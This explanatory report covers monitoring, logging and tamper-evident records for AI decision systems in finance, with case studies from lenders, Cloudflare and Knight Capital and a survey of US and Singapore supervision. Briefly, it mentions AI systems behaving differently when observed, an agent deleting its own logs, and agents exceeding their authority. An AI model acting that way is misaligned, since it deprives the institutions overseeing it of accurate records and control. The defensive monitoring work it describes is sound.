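# Detecting abnormal behaviour in the AI systems that financial institutions run: outputs, policy controls and access

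## AI decision systems in finance and three ways they go wrong

Banks, brokers, fund managers and credit bureaus use software to make decisions that people once made, such as whether to grant a loan, which orders to send to an exchange, and whether a new customer's identity papers are genuine. The software usually relies on a model, a mathematical procedure that turns data about a case into an estimate or a piece of text. Developers build many of these models with machine learning, fitting them to past cases instead of writing the rules by hand.

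An AI decision system consists of a model, the data it reads, the policy controls around it (rules that software enforces, such as a maximum loan size), and the tools, accounts and servers used to turn its estimates into financial decisions. Faults can start in any of these parts, so accuracy tests on the model alone will miss some of them.

### The path of a loan application

Suppose a graduate applies online to refinance a student loan. The lender's software collects the form, fetches a credit report from a bureau and passes both to the model. Lenders normally keep the next step a trade secret, but the Massachusetts Attorney General investigated one student lender, Earnest, and made its process public. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates the settlement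 to 10 July 2025.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an application to Earnest generally went through a "prescreen decline" stage, a "quick decline" stage and a "risk score". The first two included knockout rules, thresholds that reject an applicant outright. The model's score then determined the recommended decision and interest rate, but a human underwriter could override the recommendation. Rejected applicants got a notice with reasons. Earnest's early refinancing model was a scorecard, in which people chose the variables and set their weights, the model's parameters. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. Other lenders rely less on people. Upstart, a US lending marketplace, reports that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side.

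All of this runs on the decision infrastructure: the databases of applicants, the store that holds weights and thresholds, the passwords and keys, and the servers. Applicants never see it, but an engineer who mistypes an approval threshold there changes who gets a loan, just as a colleague who retrains the model does.

Other systems follow the same path with different contents. In the table below, "agent" means a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step.

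| System | What it reads | What it produces | Typical policy control | When a mistake shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit model | Application, credit report | Score, default probability or price | Knockout rules, approval threshold | Months or years later |
| Trading algorithm | Prices, positions, client orders | Orders to an exchange | Limits on order size and value | Often within seconds or days |
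| Customer-service language model | Customer's message, account records, written instructions | Text | Filters on questions and answers | When a customer complains or a reviewer reads the exchange |
| Agent | A task, documents, results of its own earlier steps | A chain of actions | Permissions, human approval of chosen steps | At any step, or only after the task ends |

US bank supervisors use "model" more narrowly than this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, covers quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple rule-based software, as well as generative AI and agents, which the agencies consider new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a credit model but may not cover a simple knockout rule attached to it, and it does not cover the systems in the last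 two rows of the table. Banks must still choose suitable controls for systems the guidance omits. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, mentions plans to ask banks how they use AI, including agents.

### Abnormal output, policy enforcement failure, unauthorised access

An abnormal output is a score, order, answer or action, or a series of them, that departs from what the system normally produces in comparable cases. It need not be an error. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Dave Girouard reported that the company's credit model had cut approvals and raised interest rates during the third quarter of 2025. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications had risen by more than 30%. Girouard attributed the shift to economic signals that had since faded,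 and said the system was working as designed. Upstart's management conceded later in the call that the system was "maybe overreacting". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed part of the shift to the model's design and to sampling variance, meaning chance variation in the data used to adjust the model.

Outsiders had trouble telling which explanation to believe. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found the company's account confusing and at odds with the wider market. The signal was clear, but it is harder to tell whether it was prudence or a fault. The best evidence is the repayment record of comparable borrowers, which takes time to build up.

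A policy enforcement failure occurs when a rule exists but the system, or the people around it, can bypass it. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. But the Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that individual underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018, and that Earnest had no practice of recording why. Another written policy required the compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending rules, but no employee ever sent one. Detecting that failure required someone to check for missing certifications.

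The same settlement also covers a rule that Earnest enforced consistently. Until June 2023, its software rejected every applicant who lacked at least a green card, and the Attorney General alleges that this rule itself broke the law. A monitor that checks whether controls run would have found no problem, so the lawfulness of a control needs separate review.

Unauthorised access means that a person or program reaches data, accounts or servers without permission. Prosper, an online lender, discovered an intrusion on 1 September 2025 and later established that someone had queried its customer and applicant databases between June and August. The data included Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and information from credit applications. Prosper found no evidence that the intruder had accessed customer accounts or funds. Such databases are queried routinely, so a detector has to pick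 out an unusual account, hour or volume. An intruder may also get in through a supplier. American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers* reports that an attacker learned how to reach the credit-data firm 700Credit by first breaking into one of its partners.

A single cause can produce abnormal outputs, a failed policy control and unauthorised access at once. For example, an intruder might steal an engineer's password, open a lender's parameter store, lower the approval threshold and switch off the rule that sends large loans to a human reviewer. Approvals would then rise, and three different teams might each see evidence of only one of the three problems.

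Conversely, a harmless cause can look like a break-in. Cloudflare (2025) describes a case from outside finance. The company carries and filters web traffic for other companies, and uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it comes from a bot. The model reads a file of about 60 features, which a database query rebuilds every few minutes. On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the database's permissions, the query began to return duplicate rows, and the file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features.

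Requests failed on Cloudflare's newer traffic software. On the older software, every request received a bot score of zero, so customers' bot-blocking rules blocked large numbers of real visitors. Most attempts to log in through Cloudflare's access product also failed. Because engineers had updated only part of the database, good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed, which looked like an attack. The company's status page, hosted on another company's servers, also went down by coincidence. Nobody had broken in, and a single permission change had caused the wrong bot scores, the blocked visitors, the failed logins and the pattern of outages that resembled an attack.

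### Baselines, alerts and the trade-off between them

Logging means writing records as a system runs. Monitoring means measuring those records against a baseline of normal behaviour. The software sends an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold. The matter becomes an incident when people judge it harmful or threatening enough to need an organised response.

Cloudflare's timeline shows each of these. Its baseline was a very low rate of server errors. Errors had reached customers by 11:28 UTC, an automated test detected them at 11:31, and engineers opened an incident call at 11:35. Diagnosis took about two hours, until 13:37, when the engineers were confident of the cause. They had most traffic flowing again at 14:30. At Prosper, the detection delay, from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, was two to three months.

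No alert threshold avoids every kind of mistake. If an analyst compared Upstart's weekly conversion rate with the earlier 23.9%, an alert set at a fall of one percentage point would probably go off in many ordinary weeks, and staff learn to ignore alerts like that. An alert set at five points could have not gone off at all in the third quarter, when the average fall was 3.3 points. Averaging over a month would smooth out the noise but delay detection by weeks. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed event does and how many false alarms people can check, and false alarms add up quickly in a system that makes millions of decisions.

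### Why the right answer comes late

Lenders often can't check the system's answers soon after it gives them, which makes all of this harder. A lender learns that a loan was a mistake when the borrower stops paying, which may take a year or more. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. If the lender declines an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* describes a partial remedy, in which the company matched past applicants with similar loans from elsewhere and added those to its training data.

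A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives some idea of how waiting for outcomes affects a detector, though it used mental-health data rather than loan data. The detector fired when precision, the share of positive predictions that prove correct, fell more than 5% below its baseline. When outcomes were available immediately, it fired soon after the decline began. With a week's delay it lagged by several steps, and with a delay of a month or a year it never fired. The one-month result is partly due to the simulation's length, which was little more than a month. A lender is still in a worse position, because it may make a year of bad loans before the first clear evidence arrives.

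Meanwhile institutions watch what they can measure today, chiefly the inputs and the scores. A common yardstick is the population stability index. Analysts divide scores into bands and compute

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the share of applicants in band i during the baseline period and aᵢ is the share now. Zero means no change, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift, a change in the data or the model's performance after deployment. Say that five bands each held 20% of applicants and now hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The lowest band has halved and the top one has grown by half, yet the index is only about 0.14.

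A more serious weakness of the index than its debatable cut-off is that it can miss changes in how applicants' characteristics relate to default. Solozobov deliberately corrupted data on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. When the corruption changed the applicants' characteristics, the index for those characteristics rose by as much as 1.84. When it changed only the link between characteristics and default, all four monitors necessarily showed a difference of exactly zero in every period, because they use only inputs and model outputs, and neither had changed. In practice, this kind of change occurs when applicants look the same on paper but the same income no longer covers the same debts. The opposite error, flagging changes that don't matter, is also common. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift was highly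 significant but none of the changes mattered in operation.

A credit model may still rank applicants correctly while its default probabilities become less accurate, a danger that *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes. If three groups have predicted default rates of 2, 4 and 8% and actual rates of 4, 8 and 16%, the ranking is perfect but every loan is underpriced. A lender that tests only the ranking can miss this error even after the outcomes arrive.

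### What practitioners say is missing

The broadest survey of these difficulties comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as its document AI 800-4 of March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and on 87 papers. Reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

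- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it safe against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and controls?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

This evidence shows what practitioners find hard, but it can't show how often monitoring fails, and it is more about generative AI than credit scorecards. One attendee even described finance as the sector with refined ways of finding indicators of harm.

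The functionality gaps closely match the lender's troubles. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. They lacked reliable correct answers to test against and had no settled way to tell when a model was out of date. Unlike a scorecard, a generative system can produce different outputs from the same input, so its baseline has to be a range of acceptable answers.

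In compliance monitoring, Rao and colleagues found confusion over the many changing rules and little tracking of whether users break a provider's terms of service. Attendees also asked how far anyone can trust an organisation's checks on itself, a fair question after Earnest's missing certifications. The security section names only one barrier of its own, deceptive behaviour, in which an AI system may act differently when observed. This matters a good deal for agents but hardly applies to a scorecard. Intrusions like the one at Prosper come up only indirectly, through complaints that nobody knows what to report or where. One attendee thought it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

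The operational gap is the most mundane, and it limits work on all the others. Logs are scattered across many systems. A single loan decision may leave separate records at the credit bureau, in the scoring service, in the rules software and in the database that an underwriter edits. Unless those records share an identifier and a reliable clock, an investigator can't establish which rule the software applied to which score, or who changed the result afterwards.

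## What to record: the FINOS control and supervisors' requirements

A lender can combine its scattered logs only if every part of the system records the right information from the start. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, has published an AI governance framework that catalogues risks and controls. Its logging control, *AI System Observability*, is a detailed proposal for what to record. Engineers use "observability" to mean the ability to work out what a system is doing from the records it produces.

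### What FINOS asks firms to log

The list begins with the system's inputs: customers' questions, uploaded files, and the queries that the software sends to databases while preparing an answer. Many abnormal outputs start with a bad input. Inputs also show attempted misuse, even when a filter blocks it. One blocked question may be harmless, but a long run of them suggests that somebody is looking for a way around the filter.

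The next items to record are the model's outputs (scores, classifications, generated text and decisions) and any confidence figure it supplies. Firms need these to build a baseline. For complex models, FINOS also suggests keeping some intermediate values, which help engineers find the step where a calculation went wrong.

FINOS also wants firms to record every API call (a request that one program makes to another), including the response time, the login details and either the call's contents or a cleaned-up summary. Calls that leave the firm's own servers matter most, because they show where customer data went. They also help the firm track costs, since suppliers of language models usually charge by volume and an attacker can run up the bill by sending huge numbers of requests (a "denial of wallet" attack).

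Performance measurements cover accuracy, error rates, speed and drift. Because loan outcomes come so late, a lender relies on drift tests for most of a loan's life. The wrong credit scores that Equifax sent to lenders in 2022 are a difficult case for these tests. Records of processor, memory and network use can help reveal an agent stuck in a loop, because it uses processor time whatever its other logs contain.

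Under security, FINOS lists successful logins as well as failed ones. An intruder with a stolen password may log in without a failed attempt. The last group covers the versions of the model, dataset, software library and component that were active at each moment. When approvals jump, investigators start with whatever changed that day.

FINOS then tells firms to gather the logs in one place, trace each request from component to component, record a baseline over a "sufficient period" of normal operation, and set alerts for departures from it. It doesn't specify the length of that period, an alert threshold or a retention time. The cases so far suggest keeping logs for a long time. A lender that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the ones it needed to investigate an intrusion like Prosper's, or a loan that goes bad in its second year.

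The list omits human overrides and policy-control runs that found nothing wrong, both of which matter a good deal to a lender. FINOS covers the violations that a control detects, but a control that someone has switched off detects none, so its log looks the same as that of a working control that found no violations. A lender can tell the two apart by logging every run, including the passes, and comparing the number of runs with the number of decisions. If the lender made 10,000 decisions in a week and its affordability rule ran 9,640 times, it decided 360 applications without applying the rule.

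### Signals and their innocent explanations

The table below applies the FINOS list, with those two additions, to a lender that also runs a customer-service language model. "Gateway" means the server that all requests to that model pass through.

| Kind of anomaly | Signal | Log that holds it | What a departure from baseline suggests | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal output | Weekly share of applications approved | Scoring service | A changed model, threshold or data source | A weaker economy, or an advertising campaign that drew different applicants |
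| Abnormal output | Share of missing values in the inputs | Scoring service | A broken feed from the credit bureau | More young applicants with short credit histories |
| Abnormal output | Spread of scores across bands | Scoring service | Drift, or a wrongly calculated input | A new product with its own type of borrower |
| Abnormal output | Length of answers, share of refusals | Gateway | A new model version from the supplier, or an edited prompt | Customers asking about a new topic |
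| Policy enforcement failure | Runs of each control per 100 decisions | Rules software | Someone switched off or bypassed the control | A new product that the control doesn't cover |
| Policy enforcement failure | Share of cases that each control blocks | Rules software | A loosened limit, or a filter that no longer recognises violations | Users who have learned the rule and stopped trying |
| Policy enforcement failure | Overrides per underwriter, and share without a reason | Underwriting database | Staff working around the model | One underwriter who gets the hardest cases |
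| Policy enforcement failure | Large loans with no human approval on file | Loan ledger, matched with approvals | A missing review step | An approval filed late or under another identifier |
| Unauthorised access | Successful logins by account, hour and place | Login system | A stolen password | Travel, or a change of shift |
| Unauthorised access | Rows returned to each account per day | Database | Someone copying customer data | A yearly audit, or a move to a new database |
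| Unauthorised access | Parameter or prompt versions with no approved change request | Parameter store | A change by an intruder, or by an employee without permission | An emergency repair with the paperwork still to come |
| Unauthorised access | Requests and cost per access key | Gateway | A stolen key, or a denial-of-wallet attack | Software that keeps retrying after a timeout |

Every signal can have an innocent explanation, so a monitor that treats each one separately will waste a lot of staff time. If each of the 12 signals gives a false alert on 1% of days, independently of the others, at least one will go off in a given system on about 11% of days, and a bank with 100 such systems will get around 12 false alerts a day. But two particular signals in the same system would go off together by chance on only one day in 10,000.

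The independence assumption is optimistic, because a recession changes approvals, scores and missing values all at once. Agreement between those three is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Agreement between signals from different parts of the system is more informative. A rise in approvals could have many causes, but if it starts minutes after a parameter change with no recorded authorisation, that change probably caused it. FINOS recommends comparing signals across components in this way.

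### A record for one declined loan

Suppose a fictional lender turns down an application for $18,000. A language model reads the applicant's payslips and returns a monthly income, a credit model estimates the probability of default, and the rules software compares that estimate with a ceiling. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Request identifier | 7Q4-20931, the same in every log |
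| Input hash | 9f2c…e41a, computed from the form, credit report and payslips |
| Model and parameter version | Credit model 5.3; parameter set 212, hash 40bd…77c9 |
| Prompt version | Payslip reader, prompt 14 |
| Score | Default probability 14.2% |
| Controls triggered | Default ceiling of 12%; all seven controls ran, six passed |
| Tool calls | Credit bureau: one report; payslip reader: income of $4,150 |
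| Account used | svc-underwriting-02, an account for software |
| Human override | None |
| Time | 17 November 2026: arrival 14:32:05 UTC, decision 14:32:08 UTC |
| Hash of previous record | c813…05fe |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If the applicant complains six months later, an investigator can fetch the stored documents, recompute their hash to confirm that they are the originals, and rerun credit model 5.3 with parameter set 212. If the result is again 14.2%, the system did what the lender had set it up to do, and the dispute is about whether that setup was right. If the result is 9.8%, either the software behaved differently that afternoon or the parameters were different.

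The parameter hash distinguishes between those two explanations because it changes when the parameters do. An engineer can edit a parameter without changing the version number. Comparing the hash with that of the approved set checks for unapproved changes like those at the hedge fund Two Sigma between 2021 and 2023.

The payslip reader is harder to rerun. A language model may answer the same prompt differently next time, and the supplier may have retired that version, so the record has to include the figure the model returned. If the payslips show $5,140 and the record shows $4,150, the investigator has found the error without examining the credit model.

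The override field contains the word "None" because a blank would be ambiguous. Requiring someone to complete this field before the software saves a decision would at least have exposed the unexplained overrides alleged at Earnest.

The *Decision Provenance Record*, a vendor's specification for records of credit decisions, also has fields for the reasons behind a rejection and the person who authorised the decision. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes mandatory fields for an agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a level of trust. An agent needs a record like this for every action, with one task identifier linking the task's records into a trace.

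### Keeping the log out of the system's reach

Anyone who tampers with a loan decision has a reason to tamper with its record too, and often can, because the log is a file on the same server and one administrator account can edit both. Even without malice, an agent with permission to free up disk space could delete its own log. The server should therefore send each record immediately to a separate store, where its account can add records but can't change or delete them, and where different people hold the administrator rights. Emirdag goes further and would place agents' records with a custodian independent of the agent's operator. Emirdag's and Sharif's proposals are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and have no official standing.

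Hash chaining makes later edits visible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, a change of one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. In a chain, every record includes the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the content of record i and H is the hash function.

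Suppose the declined loan is record 500 and an intruder changes its score from 14.2% to 11.2%. This changes the hash of record 500, but record 501 still contains the old hash, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. The intruder can replace the old hash in record 501, but that changes record 501's own hash and breaks the link to record 502. To keep the chain consistent, the intruder has to update every later record, up to the newest.

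The *Decision Provenance Record* describes a chain in which tampering with one record invalidates all the later ones. But an intruder who can rebuild the later records can hide the tampering, and a computer can rewrite a million records in seconds. The specification therefore puts a digital signature on every record. This works only if the signing key is kept elsewhere, since an intruder who finds it on the same server can sign the forgeries too. A firm can also copy the latest hash to an outside party every hour. An auditor who holds the 15:00 hash will then detect any later change to the records made before 15:00. Sharif makes signatures optional, so a firm that leaves them out would need the outside copy.

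An intruder might also delete the newest records, which leaves a shorter chain with no broken links. An outside copy of the latest hash helps reveal this too. Emirdag requires checks that the sequence is complete and in time order.

A chain can't show that the system failed to write a record or wrote a false one from the start. To detect those cases, the lender needs evidence from a source the intruder doesn't control, such as the credit bureau, which bills for each report, or the payment system, which logs each loan it pays out. A bureau invoice for 10,200 reports against 10,000 logged requests needs an explanation, and so does any loan without a decision record.

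Tamper evidence may also be a US recommendation. The *Decision Provenance Record* matches its hashes and signatures to a control for tamper-evident records in the US Treasury's AI risk management framework, apparently the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework of February 2026. This is a vendor's reading of how its own format fits the framework, so it is weak evidence of what the framework recommends.

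### What sampling and privacy cost

Complete logs are expensive to store, and logs that contain personal data, such as payslips, are attractive to thieves. Firms respond by keeping the contents of only some requests or by removing personal data, but both measures mean they will detect less abnormal behaviour.

Take a lender that keeps the full text of a random share s of its chatbot's conversations. If a fault affects k conversations, the chance that the log contains at least one of them is

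1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If an institution records 1% of conversations and ten are faulty, it has a less than 10% chance of recording at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the fault has to affect 299 conversations, which takes about 15 days at 20 faulty conversations a day. At a 10% sampling rate, it has to affect only 29, which takes about a day and a half. In either case, someone still has to read a recorded faulty conversation and notice the fault.

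Careless sampling is a bigger problem with agents, because one task can span several log entries. If the software keeps each entry with an independent 10% chance, a five-step task has one chance in 100,000 of being recorded in full. Deciding once per task whether to keep all of its steps or none raises that to one in ten and uses the same amount of storage. A firm can also keep every case in which a control fired or a human overrode the system. This helps with problems somebody has foreseen, but the firm still needs the random sample for the rest. Scores, versions and counts of control runs take up so little space that there is rarely a good reason not to keep them all.

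To protect privacy, FINOS asks firms to record complete inputs only where the law permits and the analysis requires them. As a compromise, Sharif proposes logging a hash of the input and leaving a marker where a firm has deleted content, so that the chain survives a customer's request for deletion. A hash can later prove that a document is the original, but it is almost useless for finding attacks. The hash of a payslip with hidden instructions to the language model looks like any other string of 64 characters, and slightly reworded versions of the same attack produce unrelated hashes.

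Hashing may not protect the customer. There are at most a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, provided the key is stored elsewhere. It seems better to keep the contents for a limited time in a separate encrypted store, and the hashes for years. After the contents are deleted, an investigator can still establish that a decision happened and which version made it, but can't rerun the decision.

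### US supervisors

US bank supervisors have published much less detail than FINOS. Their main text on models is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued in April 2026. It describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. A bank compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and if they repeatedly fall outside its own performance thresholds, it may adjust or rebuild the model. How often a bank should monitor a model depends on the model, its importance and the availability of new data. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't reveal the code. The guidance doesn't cover logs of individual decisions, protection of those logs or access to the servers.

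The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI or agents. They won't criticise a bank for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. The agencies rescinded several older documents at the same time, including the OCC's 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring models.

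Examiners began to fill the gap with questions. In June 2026, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, they were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and whether they had kill switches. By October the questions were about agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, has the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC (the federal deposit insurer) asking:

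- what limits banks place on these systems, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- how banks monitor and approve what agents do
- whether banks can clearly track and audit an agent's decisions
- whether humans remain involved in key decisions
- how a bank would shut an autonomous system down.

All of this comes from unnamed people, who said the regulators were still gathering information. The three agencies declined to comment. Still, a bank without traces could hardly answer the question about auditing, and would have trouble proving its answers to most of the others.

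On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), titled after the federal government's new term for AI. It is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, and its sixteen components include performance monitoring, cybersecurity, and documentation and auditability. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

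National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework's considerations include records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing what it did. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough when a new prompt or a supplier's update can change its behaviour, which is a good reason to log prompt versions. The OCC set no thresholds and created no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers, with no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for any tier.

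### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further in its written guidance. It issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert lists them as covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents.

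MAS expects firms to meet the guidelines in two stages. From 7 October 2027 they need oversight, an inventory of their AI and risk assessments. By 7 October 2028 they also need controls over a system's life cycle. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) lists monitoring, testing, cybersecurity and change management among the controls. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), monitoring belongs to the second stage, and AI that decides on credit or insurance needs closer scrutiny than AI that proofreads e-mails. The inventory should list the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable. Firms also need internal procedures for reporting incidents, which are separate from any duty to tell a regulator.

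It makes sense to start with the inventory, because firms can't monitor systems they don't know they have. MAS won't expect full monitoring until almost three years after it first proposed the guidelines, but a voluntary toolkit covers some of that period. MAS developed it with a consortium of 24 firms and partners and published it in March 2026. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* (2026) describes a handbook with 17 "considerations", each broken down into practices. The same article summarises the 2025 draft of the guidelines, which set a stricter standard for records: documentation good enough for an independent reviewer to understand a system and potentially reproduce its results.

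For agents, MAS plans another consultation in 2027. With a group of firms, it has already published a white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which sets out a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. When an agent proposes a payment, software intercepts the proposal, compares it with the agent's mandate and the firm's current limits, and lets it through or blocks it. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) describes a log that covers the proposal, validation, decision and execution, so blocked attempts are recorded too.

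Treblle, a software vendor, quotes SAFR as requiring this log to be append-only and tamper-evident, and to include the rules applied and the mandate used for the check. SAFR uses five factors to decide how to treat a proposal, including how novel or anomalous the proposal is. Treblle reasonably objects that a firm can't measure this without a baseline.

SAFR isn't official guidance, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR doesn't signal that any is coming. Charltons Quantum still expects inspectors to ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore later shaped supervision. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) reports that MAS has also released an open-source implementation for firms to experiment with.

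### Principles or thresholds

None of these documents gives a numeric threshold that a bank could enter into its monitoring software, and supervisors have reasons not to set one. SR 26-2 points out that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, and a fixed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that US agencies found banks had treated the agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers as prescriptive, and that some applied heavy oversight to every supplier regardless of risk. An intruder could also use a published threshold to work out how much they can do without setting off an alert.

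Bankers still complain about the result. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that SR 26-2 leaves them to sort out the problems of AI, and especially of agents, by themselves. The industry doesn't seem sure what it wants instead. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, told MAS that prescriptive rules could quickly become obsolete. It then asked how MAS defines "materially dependent" on AI, but warned against definitions that would limit firms' judgement. It also asked whether several agents running on one system need separate entries in the inventory, a practical question that firms can't answer from a principle.

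ASIFMA got part of what it wanted. The final guidelines don't require a dedicated AI committee, and basic policies are enough for low-impact uses. Anomaly detection was one of ASIFMA's examples of a low-impact internal tool, but it may not belong in that category, because if a detector stops working and nobody notices, every system it monitors loses its protection.

The dispute would be easier to settle if supervisors treated thresholds and records separately. A good alert threshold depends on the firm's own baseline, and one that suited Upstart might produce too many false alerts at a smaller lender. But the fields of a decision record, append-only storage and a minimum retention period depend much less on the lender, so supervisors could prescribe them without dictating how firms run their models. SAFR comes closest to this because it specifies what to log and leaves the limits to each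 firm's mandate, but it is voluntary and covers only agents.

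## Knight Capital, 2012: orders that did not match their instructions

Some checks need no baseline because they compare what a system did with what someone told it to do. The US broker Knight Capital lacked such a check on 1 August 2012, when its trading software lost more than $460 million. The software was fixed code with no machine learning, but the case matters for AI because *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US markets regulator, the SEC, documents that morning's signals in unusual detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

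### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the code without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

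In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused a yes/no setting on orders, called a flag, that had previously switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders. These led to 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per customer order. The SEC (2013) described the 4 million as orders in its press release but as executions in its legal order.

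Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it never meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Other investors also traded at the wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### The signals and why none of them stopped the trading

| Signal | Available from | Who could see it | Why it didn't stop the trading |
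| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old code on one server in eight | Late July | Anyone who compared the servers | Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation |
| 97 automated emails naming an error, "Power Peg disabled" | 8:01 | A group of staff | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| Parent orders already full | Shortly after 9:30 | Another part of the order-handling software | That software didn't pass the information to SMARS |
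| More shares leaving the router than customers had ordered | Shortly after 9:30 | Nobody | Knight had no control that compared the two |
| A large position in an account with a $2 million limit | The market open | Senior staff, on a risk screen called PMON | PMON couldn't block orders, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits |

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half of warning. They came from separate orders that customers had marked for trading before the open, so the fault was visible before it had cost any money. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. This is easier to see in hindsight, because a large broker's systems produce many automated messages and 97 more may not stand out. But Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so error messages naming it should have been rare. A filter that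 raises an alert when a type of error first appears, or reappears after a long absence, would probably have caught them.

The account in the last row, known as the 33 Account, came closest to being a detector. Among other things, it held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to the unfilled part of any customer order. Most of Power Peg's trades were of this kind, so the account's growth directly measured the fault. The unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew at an even pace, they passed that limit within the first second.

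Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly trace the source because the account also held positions from elsewhere. PMON's figures also fell behind and became inaccurate as volume rose. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not connected anything similar to SMARS.

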